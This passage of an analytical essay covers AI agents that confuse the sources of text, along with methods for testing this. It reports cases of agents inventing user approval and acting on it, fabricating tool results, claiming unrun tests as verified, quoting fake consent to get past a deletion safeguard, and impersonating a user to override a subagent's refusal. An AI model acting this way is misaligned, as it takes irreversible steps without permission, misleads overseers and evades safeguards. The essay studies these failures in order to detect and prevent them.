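If the agent names the wrong source, acts on it, and a sound probe shows the same mistake, the agent has almost certainly made a source error. Disagreement among these three results is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes, some unrelated to sources.

An agent that reports correctly but acts wrongly may have the information and not use it. Okcu and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three failures that they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway. With sources, it's also possible that the question prompted the agent to check the transcript for an answer that it never looked up while working. To separate the two, a tester can state the true source in the copy that continues the task. If the agent now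 acts correctly, it was missing the source. If it still acts wrongly, it needs a better rule about which requests to accept from each source.

Some apparent disagreements are reasonable caution. Okcu and colleagues measure the gap between belief and action as the expected value that the agent gives up:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[v(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}[v(s,a)]$$

In their maze, $s$ is the state the agent might be in, $v$ is the value of an action in that state, $a$ is the action the agent took, and $a'$ is any action it could have taken. The average uses the beliefs that a probe found in the model. The same calculation works if $s$ is the source of an item. Suppose booking the 940-euro flight is worth 10 if the agent made up the limit and −30 if the user set it, and rejecting the flight is worth 0. An agent that is 90% sure it made up the limit should book, because booking has an expected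 value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, which the agent would give up by rejecting the flight. At 70%, booking has an expected value of −2, so rejecting is better. That agent could answer "I probably suggested it" and still treat the limit as binding without contradicting itself.

When an agent's report is wrong but its action is right, the agent often had another reason for the action, such as a low price, or it leans towards one answer when asked. When a probe is right but both the report and the action are wrong, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use. Okcu and colleagues could easily redirect the model's choice by replacing its reasoning text, but editing internal states that their probes could read had little effect. Behaviour alone can't settle such cases, because misreading a source and trusting it too much produce the same behaviour.

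When a model's answers and actions seem to disagree, the tester should read the answers before trying to explain why. Leong originally found that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery in 148 of 150 trials and tried to delete the files in 149, so it seemed to act against its own belief almost every time. Leong had scored detection by searching the responses for keywords. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two model judges read the full responses, there was no response that both judges read as calling the notice fabricated. In nearly all of them, GPT-4.1-mini had used the keywords to deny that there was a problem, for example by writing that it saw no sign of fabrication. Leong withdrew the original interpretation.

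### Controls

Style is difficult to control when the sources write differently. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. For half the ideas and half the sentences, people worked alone. For the rest, they could enter only text copied from a chatbot. About a week later, in a memory test that few had expected, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they had to say whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with the chatbot's help.

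| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as well, and did worse than chance at identifying its source. But 58% of participants said that style, such as tone, grammar or length, sometimes helped them decide, so the scores mix memory with recognition of style. Zindulka and colleagues reply that in other studies, people asked to spot AI text score only about 50–55%. That comparison probably understates how much style helped here, because participants were judging their own writing, which they know better than a stranger's. With an agent, a tester can remove most of this problem by placing the same text under different sources.

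An item's position in the conversation can also reveal its source. If the user always speaks first and the agent's suggestions always come later, the agent can answer from position alone. Each source should therefore appear equally often early and late. To check whether plausibility reveals the source, the tester can show a fresh copy of the model the items without any history and ask who probably said each one. Any item that it mostly assigns to one source needs rewriting.

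The order of the answer options can also affect accuracy. In one experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, listing "internal" before "external" reduced the odds of a correct answer about supplied words by 43%. A second experiment found no reliable effect. Since order may or may not matter in a given test, testers should use both orders equally often.

Agents sometimes misread the items they are given. In the same paper, the smallest model miscopied 63% of the supplied words in one condition, but it named the right source for all 53 words that it copied correctly. A score based on every word would have counted its reading errors as source errors. Evaluators can avoid this by having the agent repeat each item when it first appears and scoring misread items separately.

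Other items reach the agent and then drop out of the context window. The harness may compact them, or the program that runs the model may cut off the start of a long input. The paper's experiments used the default context length in Ollama, the program that ran its models, so long runs could in principle have lost their beginnings. A tester should save the exact input of the final call and check that each item is still there. If an item is missing, the agent can only guess, and a wrong answer is not evidence about how it reads tags.

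Two further checks come from Leong. The first is to include a harmless case, to catch agents that are suspicious of everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt about every forged notice, but when told to look for problems, it also expressed doubt about a neutral maintenance note in all 150 trials. The second is to count distinct responses, because a model run with little randomness may repeat the same answer. In a later set of runs, Leong found 25 cases of stated doubt followed by deletion, but only 12 different texts among them.

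### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a test has 100 items from the user and 100 that the agent generated, and the agent must label each one "user" or "self". Model A answers "user" for 90 of the user's items and 60 of its own. Model B answers "user" for 65 of the user's items and 35 of its own. Model A gets 90 + 40 right and Model B gets 65 + 65, so both score 130 out of 200, or 65%.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two things that this figure combines. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence that the user wrote it. The user's items give more on average, but the two sets overlap. The model answers "user" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The measure $d'$ ("d prime") is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations, and $c$ shows how far the threshold lies from the midpoint:

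$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of user items that the model labels "user", and $F$ is the share of its own items that it labels "user". The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

For model A, $z(0.90) = 1.28$ and $z(0.60) = 0.25$. That gives $d' = 1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$ and $c = -(1.28 + 0.25)/2 = -0.77$. For model B, $z(0.65) = 0.385$ and $z(0.35) = -0.385$, so $d' = 0.77$ and $c = 0$. A is better at telling the sources apart, but it has a strong response bias towards "user". (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* treats the model's own words as the signal, so a negative $c$ there means a bias towards "self".)

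For every 100 items of each kind, A would make 60 self-to-other errors and 10 other-to-self errors, while B would make 35 of each. A would often mistake its own guesses for instructions, like the agent that enforced "your 900-euro limit", but would seldom mistake someone else's check for its own. That makes A the worse choice for an agent that deletes files on the user's instructions, and B the worse choice where outsiders may write text in the agent's voice. A would also be easier to improve, because moving its threshold to the midpoint would let it get about 70% right if its $d'$ stayed the same, whereas B has no bias to remove.

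Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. In a long session, most of the text may well come from the agent. If 80% of the items came from the agent, A would score 50% and B would still score 65%. If 80% came from the user, A would score 80%.

These formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread for both sources, and one pair of shares isn't enough to test this. If the evidence for an agent's own items varied about 1.4 times as much as the evidence for the user's, A and B would separate the two equally well, and B would do better at any higher ratio. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits language models with a version that allows unequal spreads.

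Perfect scores cause another problem, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction adds half an answer to each count and one item to each total. With this correction, a perfect run gets a $d'$ of 2.77 with five items from each source and 3.38 with ten. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* computes $d'$ separately for each conversation, which shows differences between conversations, but the maximum $d'$ then depends on the length of each test.

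### Separating memory from guessing

If a test offers only two answers, one for each source, an agent can't say that it has never seen an item. Adding "new" as a third answer makes the test more realistic but also gives each answer more possible causes. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) presents a family of models that divide an answer into steps and give each step a probability.

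In the two-source version, the agent detects an old item with probability $D$. If it detects the item, it identifies the source with probability $d$, which is unrelated to $d'$. If it detects the item but doesn't identify the source, it guesses "user" with probability $a$. If it doesn't detect the item, it guesses that the item is old with probability $b$, and then guesses "user" with probability $g$. The table traces an item from the user when $D = 0.8$, $d = 0.5$, $a = g = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$.

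| What happens | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the item and knows the source | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | user (correct) |
| Detects the item, guesses "user" | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 | user (correct) |
| Detects the item, guesses "self" | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 | self (wrong) |
| Misses the item, guesses "old", then "user" | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 | user (correct) |
| Misses the item, guesses "old", then "self" | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 | self (wrong) |
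| Misses the item, answers "new" | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | new |

The agent credits the item correctly 62% of the time, credits it wrongly 22% of the time and calls it new 16% of the time. More than a third of its correct answers are guesses. A tester who looked only at the items that the agent called old would find 74% of them credited correctly, although the agent can identify the source without guessing for only half the items that it detects.

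In practice, the tester sees only the answers and has to estimate the parameters from them, which is why the test needs new items. In this example, the agent calls 20% of the new items old, so $b = 0.2$, and splits them evenly between the sources, so $g = 0.5$. It calls 16% of the old items new, and since that share equals $(1 - D)(1 - b)$, $D$ must be 0.8. It attributes 22% of the old items to the wrong source, so $d = 0.5$ if $a$ equals $g$. The assumption about $a$ is necessary because, with separate values of $D$ and $d$ for each source, the model has seven unknowns and there are only six independent proportions in the answers.

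Suppose the same agent now guesses "user" 90% of the time and nothing else changes. It credits about 80% of the user's items correctly but only 44% of its own. Without the model, the agent would seem to remember the user's items much better than its own, although $d$ is 0.5 for both. *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, by Riefer, Hu and Batchelder, showed that such biases can distort the conclusions of published experiments on people.

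Metzger and colleagues recently applied such a model to people's memory for AI text. Their version has an extra step, in which a person who forgets the website may still remember whether AI or people wrote its content. Participants distinguished old statements from new ones well, with a detection probability of 0.79. The probability of remembering the website was 0.01 for AI sites and 0.05 for human ones. When participants had forgotten the website, the probability of remembering its type was zero for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. Since participants hardly remembered the websites, the result doesn't show that AI authorship is especially forgettable. The extra step would suit tests for document errors, where an agent may remember that a claim came from a hotel's email but not which hotel sent it.

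Zindulka and colleagues fitted separate models to the ideas and the sentences. Participants detected 86% of both, but the probability of knowing the source was 0.39 for ideas and 0.62 for sentences. When they didn't know, they tended to attribute ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot. The models reproduced the average answers well, but not how answers varied together. One likely reason is that each model uses a single probability for all ideas, even though accuracy about ideas ranged from 38% to 92% depending on who wrote what. Someone testing agents would do better to fit each condition separately.

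Researchers have also long disagreed about whether source memory is all-or-nothing. Batchelder and Riefer's model assumes that a person either knows the source or guesses, whereas signal detection theory assumes that the evidence varies by degree. The psychologist Kinchla criticised the model on these grounds. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring* replied that most of this criticism relied on simple tests of whether an item is old or new, and that judging sources is more complicated. Either assumption could hold for an agent, because reading an intact role tag may be close to all-or-nothing, while judging by style is probably a matter of degree. If scoring methods based on the two assumptions rank a set of models differently, the ranking depends on an assumption that nobody has tested for those models.

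### Does confidence track correctness?

An agent that can detect its own uncertainty can search the transcript or ask the user, so a source test should also collect confidence ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is how well the level of the ratings matches actual accuracy, from sensitivity, which is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticizes expected calibration error, a common score, for mixing the two properties.

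Two measures of sensitivity compare every right answer with every wrong one. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma counts the pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, subtracts the pairs in which the wrong answer does, and divides by the total of both, ignoring ties. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation between confidence and correctness. Type 2 AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no relation.

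Suppose model B reports high confidence for 91 of its 130 right answers and 35 of its 70 wrong ones, and low confidence for the rest. Of the 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 3,185, the wrong one does in 1,365, and 4,550 are ties. Gamma is (3,185 − 1,365) / 4,550 = 0.40. Type 2 AUC counts each tie as half, so it is (3,185 + 2,275) / 9,100 = 0.60. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* describes the usual method for a finer scale. The tester takes each confidence level as a cut-off and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUC is the area under the resulting curve.

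Type 2 AUC is generally the better choice. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that correlation measures can change with response bias, such as a preference for high ratings. Type 2 AUC avoids that problem but still depends on how hard the task is, according to *The future of metacognition research*. An agent with better source judgments may therefore get a higher AUC without judging itself any better. Another measure, meta-$d'$, is the value of $d'$ that best fits the confidence ratings. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* covers 17 measures, including the ratio of meta-$d'$ to ordinary $d'$. A ratio well below 1 means that the ratings contain less information than the source judgments do.

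Short tests often make these measures impossible to compute, because there are no pairs to compare when the answers are all right or all wrong. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* could not compute gamma in more than half of the possible cases because accuracy or confidence didn't vary. Pooling the sources can also mislead. In the experiment where the models scored perfectly on their own words, they were slightly less confident about those words than about supplied ones. Pooling the two would have made high confidence look like a sign of error, so the paper computed Type 2 AUC on the supplied words alone. Comparing models also requires using the same rating scale, since *Rescaling confidence* (2026) treats the scale's design as a possible influence on the result.

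The AI Memory Gap study illustrates weak sensitivity in practice. When both the idea and the sentence were their own, participants were about 11 points more confident on a 100-point scale if they were right about the idea's source than if they were wrong. When they had written up a chatbot's idea themselves, their confidence still averaged 80, but confidence had a slight negative correlation with being right (−0.09). If they had checked only the attributions they felt unsure about, they would have missed most of the ideas they had wrongly claimed as their own.

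## The agent's own output credited to the user or the world

The harness returns an agent's own words to the model under the role "assistant", which should make them the easiest for it to trace. In an experiment on six open models, however, most could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones after a short delay. Users of commercial agents have also reported cases in which the agent writes a message in the user's voice, obeys it, and says that the user sent it.

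### A word-pair test for models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026) tests whether a model can distinguish words it was given from words it produced. In each trial, the model gets the first word of a pair. Half the trials also supply the second word, which the model copies, and the other half leave a blank for the model to fill with a word of its own. The model then rates how closely the two words are related. In a later test, it labels each second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The six models tested were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

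When the source question came straight after the pair, all six models attributed 100% of their own words correctly. A model that answers "internal" whenever it is unsure would also get this score, and most of the models leaned towards that answer. In a version that spread each trial over four turns, the smallest Gemma attributed all its own words correctly but also labelled about half of the supplied words as its own. Copying errors don't explain this, because it correctly attributed only 53.5% of the supplied words that it had copied accurately.

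A second experiment added a delay. The model worked through ten or twenty pairs, half of them with supplied words, before the source questions began. Each question showed the first word of a pair and asked where its partner had come from. Every model did 200 runs in each condition, for a total of 72,000 answers.

Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own, answering "external" for the other 62% of their own words. A model that could not distinguish the sources would answer "external" equally often for both. For most of the models, $d'$, which measures how well a model separates two sources regardless of its bias, was close to zero.

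Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. Its performance alone could account for most of the 15-point gap in the averages, leaving very little for the other five models. A version of Gemma 3 27B that Google had trained to run at reduced numerical precision was at the opposite extreme. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it called all of its own words external, and in the other 24 it labeled all of them correctly. One would expect this from a model that gives the same answer throughout a run.

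The paper interprets the difference between 76% and 38% as a real advantage for supplied words, which in people tend to leave more perceptual and contextual detail. The $d'$ values are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. If supplied words had left better evidence, the models would have distinguished the two sources, and most didn't. Those models had a default answer that happened to be correct for supplied words.

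Part of that default may come from the test. Each question shows only the first word of the pair, which the experimenters always supplied. A model that answers about that word instead of its missing partner will say "external" every time. Showing the second word as well would be an easy way to check this.

### What feedback changed

In half the conditions, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer. During the test, this feedback included whether the answer was right and what the true source was. With feedback, average accuracy on the models' own words rose from 38% to 57%, but average accuracy on supplied words fell from 76% to 57%. Feedback removed the average bias but did not change overall accuracy.

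The average model still did little better than a coin toss, even though the transcript now gave the source of almost every word in plain text. The notes had also appeared while the model was working through the pairs, and they identified the type of trial it had just completed. Feedback nearly quadrupled the odds that a model would miscopy a supplied word.

The models differed widely around these averages. With ten pairs, Llama 3.3 70B improved from a $d'$ of 2.01 to 2.28, while the smallest Gemma fell to −0.95, so it was wrong more often than right. A small part of that reversal could be an artefact. With five words of each kind, a model that repeats the source named in the last note will be right only four times in nine, because five of the nine remaining words are of the other kind. But that would give a $d'$ of about −0.3, so most of the reversal needs another explanation.

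Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate, but its confidence became misleading. Its Type 2 AUC was 0.34, where 0.5 would mean no relation between confidence and correctness, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. This figure pools both kinds of word, and it is low mostly because the model's confidence levels differed between the two kinds. Within the supplied words, its confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without. Researchers can take some reassurance from this, but it doesn't help a user, who sees one confidence rating and doesn't know which kind of word it belongs to.

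Across all six models, confidence ratings were nearly useless for detecting wrong answers. Right answers got ratings 0.06 points higher than wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Ratings depended far more on which model gave the answer than on whether the answer was right.

### The same bias as in people?

The experiment by Garrison, Bond and colleagues showed that people have the same bias. The human study that supplied the word pairs for the models had a similar result, and its participants were as confident when they attributed imagined words to the wrong source as when they attributed them to the right one.

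The resemblance is probably superficial. People do well above chance on such tests despite their bias, whereas most of the models were biased and could hardly tell the sources apart. In people, a closely related word comes to mind so easily that it leaves few traces of having been thought up, and they later take it for something they saw or heard. In the models, relatedness made almost no difference to source judgments, although it made copying slightly more accurate when the source question was asked immediately. The comparison is also loose, since the human studies used different designs and numbers of trials.

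### How far the result carries

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, come from only two families, and are much weaker than the models behind current agents. The paper suggests that performance depends on how many parameters are active for each token, because Llama 4, the largest model, uses only part of its network at a time and did no better than much smaller models. This is weak evidence, since Llama 4 was the only model of that type tested.

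Every model ran at one decoding setting, with randomness turned off. The answer format also mattered, and I suspect it mattered more than the decoding. It had room only for a source and a confidence rating, so a model could not first write out which pair the question referred to and look for the blank, as an agent that reasons before it answers can.

The researchers left the context window at Ollama's default length. The paper doesn't give the Ollama version or the machines' memory, and the default depends on both. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory, while an older version of Ollama's *FAQ* gives 2,048 for all machines. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, the program drops the oldest messages when the input is too long and, at its normal settings, shows no warning.

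A rough estimate from the published prompts puts a run with ten pairs and no feedback at a little under 2,000 tokens, and one with twenty pairs at perhaps 2,500. Feedback adds more than a hundred tokens to each message, bringing the totals to about 4,000 and 7,000. A window of 2,048 tokens would therefore have cut early pairs from every condition except the shortest, and a window of 4,000 would have affected mainly the runs with feedback. The researchers used a computing cluster, so the window may well have been large enough to hold every run in full.

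The main finding looks fairly safe, because most models were already near chance in the shortest runs. Llama 3.3 70B also did well on the same material, which it could not have done if the pairs had been missing, but it is a larger model and may have run on a machine with a larger context window. The results with feedback are less certain, especially the finding that feedback helped less when the list was longer.

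The experiment shows that a model can fail to identify which words were its own even when the whole exchange is in its context. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in the agents people now use, for which the evidence consists of individual cases.

### Messages that the user never sent

*The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases in which the agent wrote the user's reply itself. In January 2026, Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list the five worst typos. The agent found five real typos, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, the agent had failed to find all the cheap flights it was looking for and asked whether it should run the search again. It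 then replied to itself that the results were enough, thanked itself for getting past a captcha, and said, as Dwyer, that he would check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer's later article collected other cases. A Reddit user reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too" (the H100 is a costly Nvidia processor) and then claimed that the instruction came from the user. Dwyer also reports a case from another reader, in which Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (save its changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as the user's approval.

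*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same thing in agents that ran unattended and periodically checked on the training of other models. Between checks, the agent would write a message, label it as coming from a human, and act on it. Some of these messages told it to change how it did the monitoring, and it did. The post's examples come from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models. In a case from the comments, the agent had asked whether to commit its work and update a file of standing instructions. After a notice that a background task had finished, a message appeared that said yes to both and added a new default for future experiments. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed it. The agent agreed and dropped the message, unlike the agent that had argued with Dwyer.

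In the flight search and the commenter's commit, the agent had asked a question, and the invented message answered it. This fits the training of language models, which teaches them to continue text of any kind, including both sides of a conversation. The most likely text after "Want me to commit this?" is a reply. Normally the model produces a marker that ends its turn, and the harness waits for the user. If the model keeps writing instead, it will write the user's answer. A model that writes past the end of its turn could also produce the unprompted messages in the monitoring loops. The source error occurs when the model later reads such a message as the user's.

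An invented decision can also turn up long after an agent invented it. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a group of agents that share a store of documents. While reading one agent's reasoning, Ward saw a line saying roughly that "Phil" (Ward) had decided on a certain approach. Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent couldn't say where the line came from, and Ward concluded that an earlier agent had written it into a document. This had happened a few times.

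Ward attributes this to models' habit of describing joint work in phrases such as "you approved", which can put a false decision in the record without any malfunction. That seems plausible, but nobody saw the earlier agent write the line. The agent may have invented the decision or misunderstood something Ward said.

None of these reports gives a rate. Dwyer suspects that people notice the error only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, harmless cases mostly go unnoticed, and the published cases are worse than typical.

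Anthropic has a better view, because it monitors its own employees' use of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports three relevant cases:

- An agent was tracking how many alerts in a row had gone by without a human response. It claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count. It had made up the user's name as well.
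- A safeguard allowed a deletion only with the user's explicit approval. The agent supplied a quotation from the user that asked it to bypass the limit. The user did send an approval message after the agent had mentioned deleting a job, but never wrote the quoted words.
- A subagent, which does part of the work for the main agent, refused to post a code review because no user had ordered it. The main agent started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had only typed "post".

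Only the invented praise looks like a plain source error. In the code review case, the main agent acted knowingly, since it noted in its reasoning that the new subagent might treat the message as the user's instruction. The deletion could be a source error, a knowing misattribution, or an exaggeration of an approval that the user really gave.

Anthropic puts cases like the deletion and the code review at under 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and erratic behaviour like the invented praise at under 0.001%. If a completion is a single model response, a long session can contain hundreds of them, and a rate just below 0.01% would mean one case in every few dozen such sessions. The true rate of invented consent could be lower than these figures, because they include other kinds of workaround, or higher, because they include only what an automated monitor caught. In Anthropic's separate behavioural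 tests, the model invented inputs less often than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November, whose rates may differ.

### Tool results that never arrived

An agent can credit its own text to a tool as easily as to a person. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises complaints users had filed by early June. When Claude Code runs several tool calls at once and one fails, the harness cancels the others, and their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 then sometimes wrote the output it would have expected, such as confirmation that a file was saved or a test passed, and continued as if the tool had returned it. In one complaint, it also made up a user instruction. In another, it began describing results while the tasks were still running.

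The page's author sells a handbook about false claims of success by Claude Code, and so has a reason to make the problem look big, but the account is specific enough to test. A tester can deliberately cancel one call in a batch, leave its result empty, and see what the agent reports. The tester should also repeat the test with a clear error message in place of the empty result, because an empty result can also mean that a command succeeded without printing anything.

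What the agent does next indicates whether it made a source error. If it writes "all tests pass" to please the user but would admit, when asked in a copy of the session, that no result came back, it has misreported. If it answers that the tool returned a pass, and then relies on that pass in its own work, it has probably mistaken its expectation for the tool's output. The summary's advice to rerun the command independently and ignore what the agent said about it works in both cases.

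### Planned, and then reported as done

In a planned-as-done error, the agent may not have made a tool call, whereas an invented tool result follows a call it did make. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes examples of the model's shortcomings in everyday work inside the company. In one, the model claimed to have tested work "end to end" when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security issue "from a test it didn't run".

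*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes these cases in more detail. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards.) In one, the agent changed a workflow for reporting revenue and ran four checks that didn't require starting it. It told the user the change was "verified end-to-end", but the workflow failed when the user ran it straight away.

In the security case, the agent opened a test session to find out whether two credentials with the same name could get mixed up. It did nothing in that session but still reported that one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials. When the user objected, the agent confirmed that the session contained no events and wrote that "we never looked".

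The security case is the better candidate for a planned-as-done error. The agent had planned a specific test and had even opened a session for it, and the report then treated the test as if it had taken place. In the revenue case, all four checks were real, and the agent may have described them too generously. The agent's later confessions don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because a model that reads its own transcript after a complaint can see that a test is missing but has no record of why it wrote the sentence.

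A subtler version involves the order of events. In an otherwise successful session, the agent said that a proposed code change was "verified by tonight's run", but it had edited the code after that run, so the run had tested an earlier version. To catch this error, a checker has to compare the order of the edits and tests, not just confirm that the log contains a test.

According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, Anthropic had Claude screen 886 internal sessions and found 16 false claims that work was done or verified, about 1.8%. The agent more often stated unverified guesses as fact, with 41 cases. Claude flagged only clear problems that a competent employee would have avoided, so the real numbers are probably higher. The counts also mix source errors with carelessness and misreporting. In tests of the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic found fewer false claims of completion than in previous models.

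This should be the easiest error in the group to catch automatically. The harness logs every tool call, and the agent can't add an entry just by claiming it made a call. The summary of complaints about Opus 4.8 recommends a small program that holds back any claim of completion until a call that verifies it appears in the log.

### Is it the harness or the model?

When an agent wrongly insists that the user said something, two obvious explanations are that the harness mislabelled the text or that the model misread a correct label. Dwyer first blamed the harness, partly because Claude's claim was so confident, but later reported doubts about that explanation.

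The forum post is evidence against a simple labelling bug, because the model wrote the label for a human speaker into its own text. A mistake in the harness's labels would not cause that. One commenter suspected that the tags themselves had failed, for example because the model garbled them and then continued as if it were inside the user's turn. The complaints about invented tool results also point partly to the model, since users reported that the problem went away when they switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 in the same harness. But the harness had contributed by cancelling the calls, and the reports were users' impressions, not a controlled comparison.

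In the word-pair experiment, most of the models failed even though the harness was simple and the inputs carried ordinary role labels. Small models can therefore make this error without a harness bug. It is unclear whether the same is true of a model as strong as Opus.

The best evidence would be the exact input the model received when it made the claim. Screenshots show what the harness displayed to the user, which can differ from what it sent to the model.

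| What the saved input contains | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| The invented message under "user", though nobody typed it | The harness mislabelled it |
| The invented message under "assistant" | The model misread a correct label |
| A summary that names the wrong speaker | The compaction step |
| No such message anywhere | The model made it up when it cited it |

With the saved input, a developer can also rerun the same call many times, changing one thing. If the model still credits the user when the label is correct, and another model given the same input doesn't, the harness isn't the cause. If the error disappears when the developer corrects a label, the harness caused it. Dwyer's readers linked the error to conversations near the limit of the context window. The input is long in those conversations, but the harness may also have replaced messages with a summary, so a test should vary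 input length and summarization separately.

Another possible explanation, which neither suspected cause covers alone, is that the model can no longer see its earlier reasoning. In a comment collected with *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a reader quotes documentation from several companies, according to which many models lose the reasoning from their earlier turns once the user sends a new message. Anthropic's newer models keep it by default, though the commenter's informal test suggested that Claude Code discards it anyway. People recognise their own ideas partly by remembering the thinking that produced them. A model that can see "Please deploy" but not the reasoning that led to it lacks a similar cue. Nobody seems to have tested whether keeping the reasoning reduces these errors, though such a test would take little effort.

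The model is the more likely source of the error in most of the published cases, since it wrote the invented words in all of them and the label too in some. The source of the error in Dwyer's own cases is still unknown, because he published screenshots but not the input.

### Why invented consent costs the most

When an agent wrongly believes that the user agreed to something, it has no reason to ask the user, who is the only person who could correct it. An invented test result can also do a lot of damage, but anyone can catch it by running the test again.

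This error can also occur when it does the most harm. Agents ask for permission mainly before steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing, deleting or shutting something down. If an agent mistakes a message it invented for the answer, it takes the step without permission. The cases above involve a deployment, two commits, a processor and a deletion. Dwyer was running his agent with its permission prompts switched off, and he was lucky that it was working on small websites, where he could reverse the damage within minutes.

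Other agents then inherit the mistake. Ward argues that an agent may challenge a wrong claim but will usually comply if it reads that the human decided something, because it was trained to defer to human decisions. Ward has no experiment to support this, and the agent in his story accepted his correction immediately. But he had to be present to correct it, and he was building the system to work without him there.

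This error also leaves a record that blames the wrong person. A false log entry such as "user approved deletion" will mislead whoever investigates the loss. The Fable 5 card describes an agent that tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* reports that the agent had saved this trick in its notes during an earlier session, and that a permission check stopped it. The agent did not make a source error, because it knew who had written the code. If it had succeeded, though, everyone who later read the project's history would have made one by crediting the code to a human.

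A commenter on the forum post raised a more speculative worry. Training rewards agents both for following instructions and for finishing tasks, and the two can conflict. An agent that falsely remembers the user's permission to skip a failing test no longer faces that conflict. If training rewards the finished task without checking whether the user gave permission, it could make such false memories more common. No published case shows this happening, but the deletion in the Fable 5.1 card is consistent with it, because the experiment needed the computing capacity that the deletion would free.

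The deletion also exposes a flaw in the safeguard, which required the user's approval but accepted the agent's quotation as proof of it. The harness could have searched the user's actual messages for the quoted words. It would be better still for the harness to ask the user directly and record the answer somewhere the model can't write. In the code review case, a separate classifier that screens the agent's tool calls blocked the command, even though the message to the subagent was presented as coming from the user. None of these measures would have helped Ward, whose agents read the decision in a document that any of them could edit.

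## Outside text accepted as the agent's own

People sometimes mistake an idea they once heard for a new one of their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In the Lisbon example, the agent similarly mistook a travel agency's fare comparison for the result of its own search. Nobody knows how often agents do this, but researchers have tested whether language models can tell their own writing from other people's and whether they notice when someone else has written part of their reply. Both abilities would help prevent this mistake.

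### Unconscious plagiarism in people

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiment on cryptomnesia in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. According to a Southern Methodist University blog, the categories included sports and musical instruments, and each student gave four examples in each of four categories. The students then had to recall only their own examples, and finally to add new ones that nobody had mentioned. According to a book on writing quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75% of the students listed at least one of somebody else's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

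These figures measure how many people made at least one error, and each person had 16 chances to make one. The error rate per answer was only about 3–9%. At a rate of 8% per answer, roughly three in four people would make at least one error.

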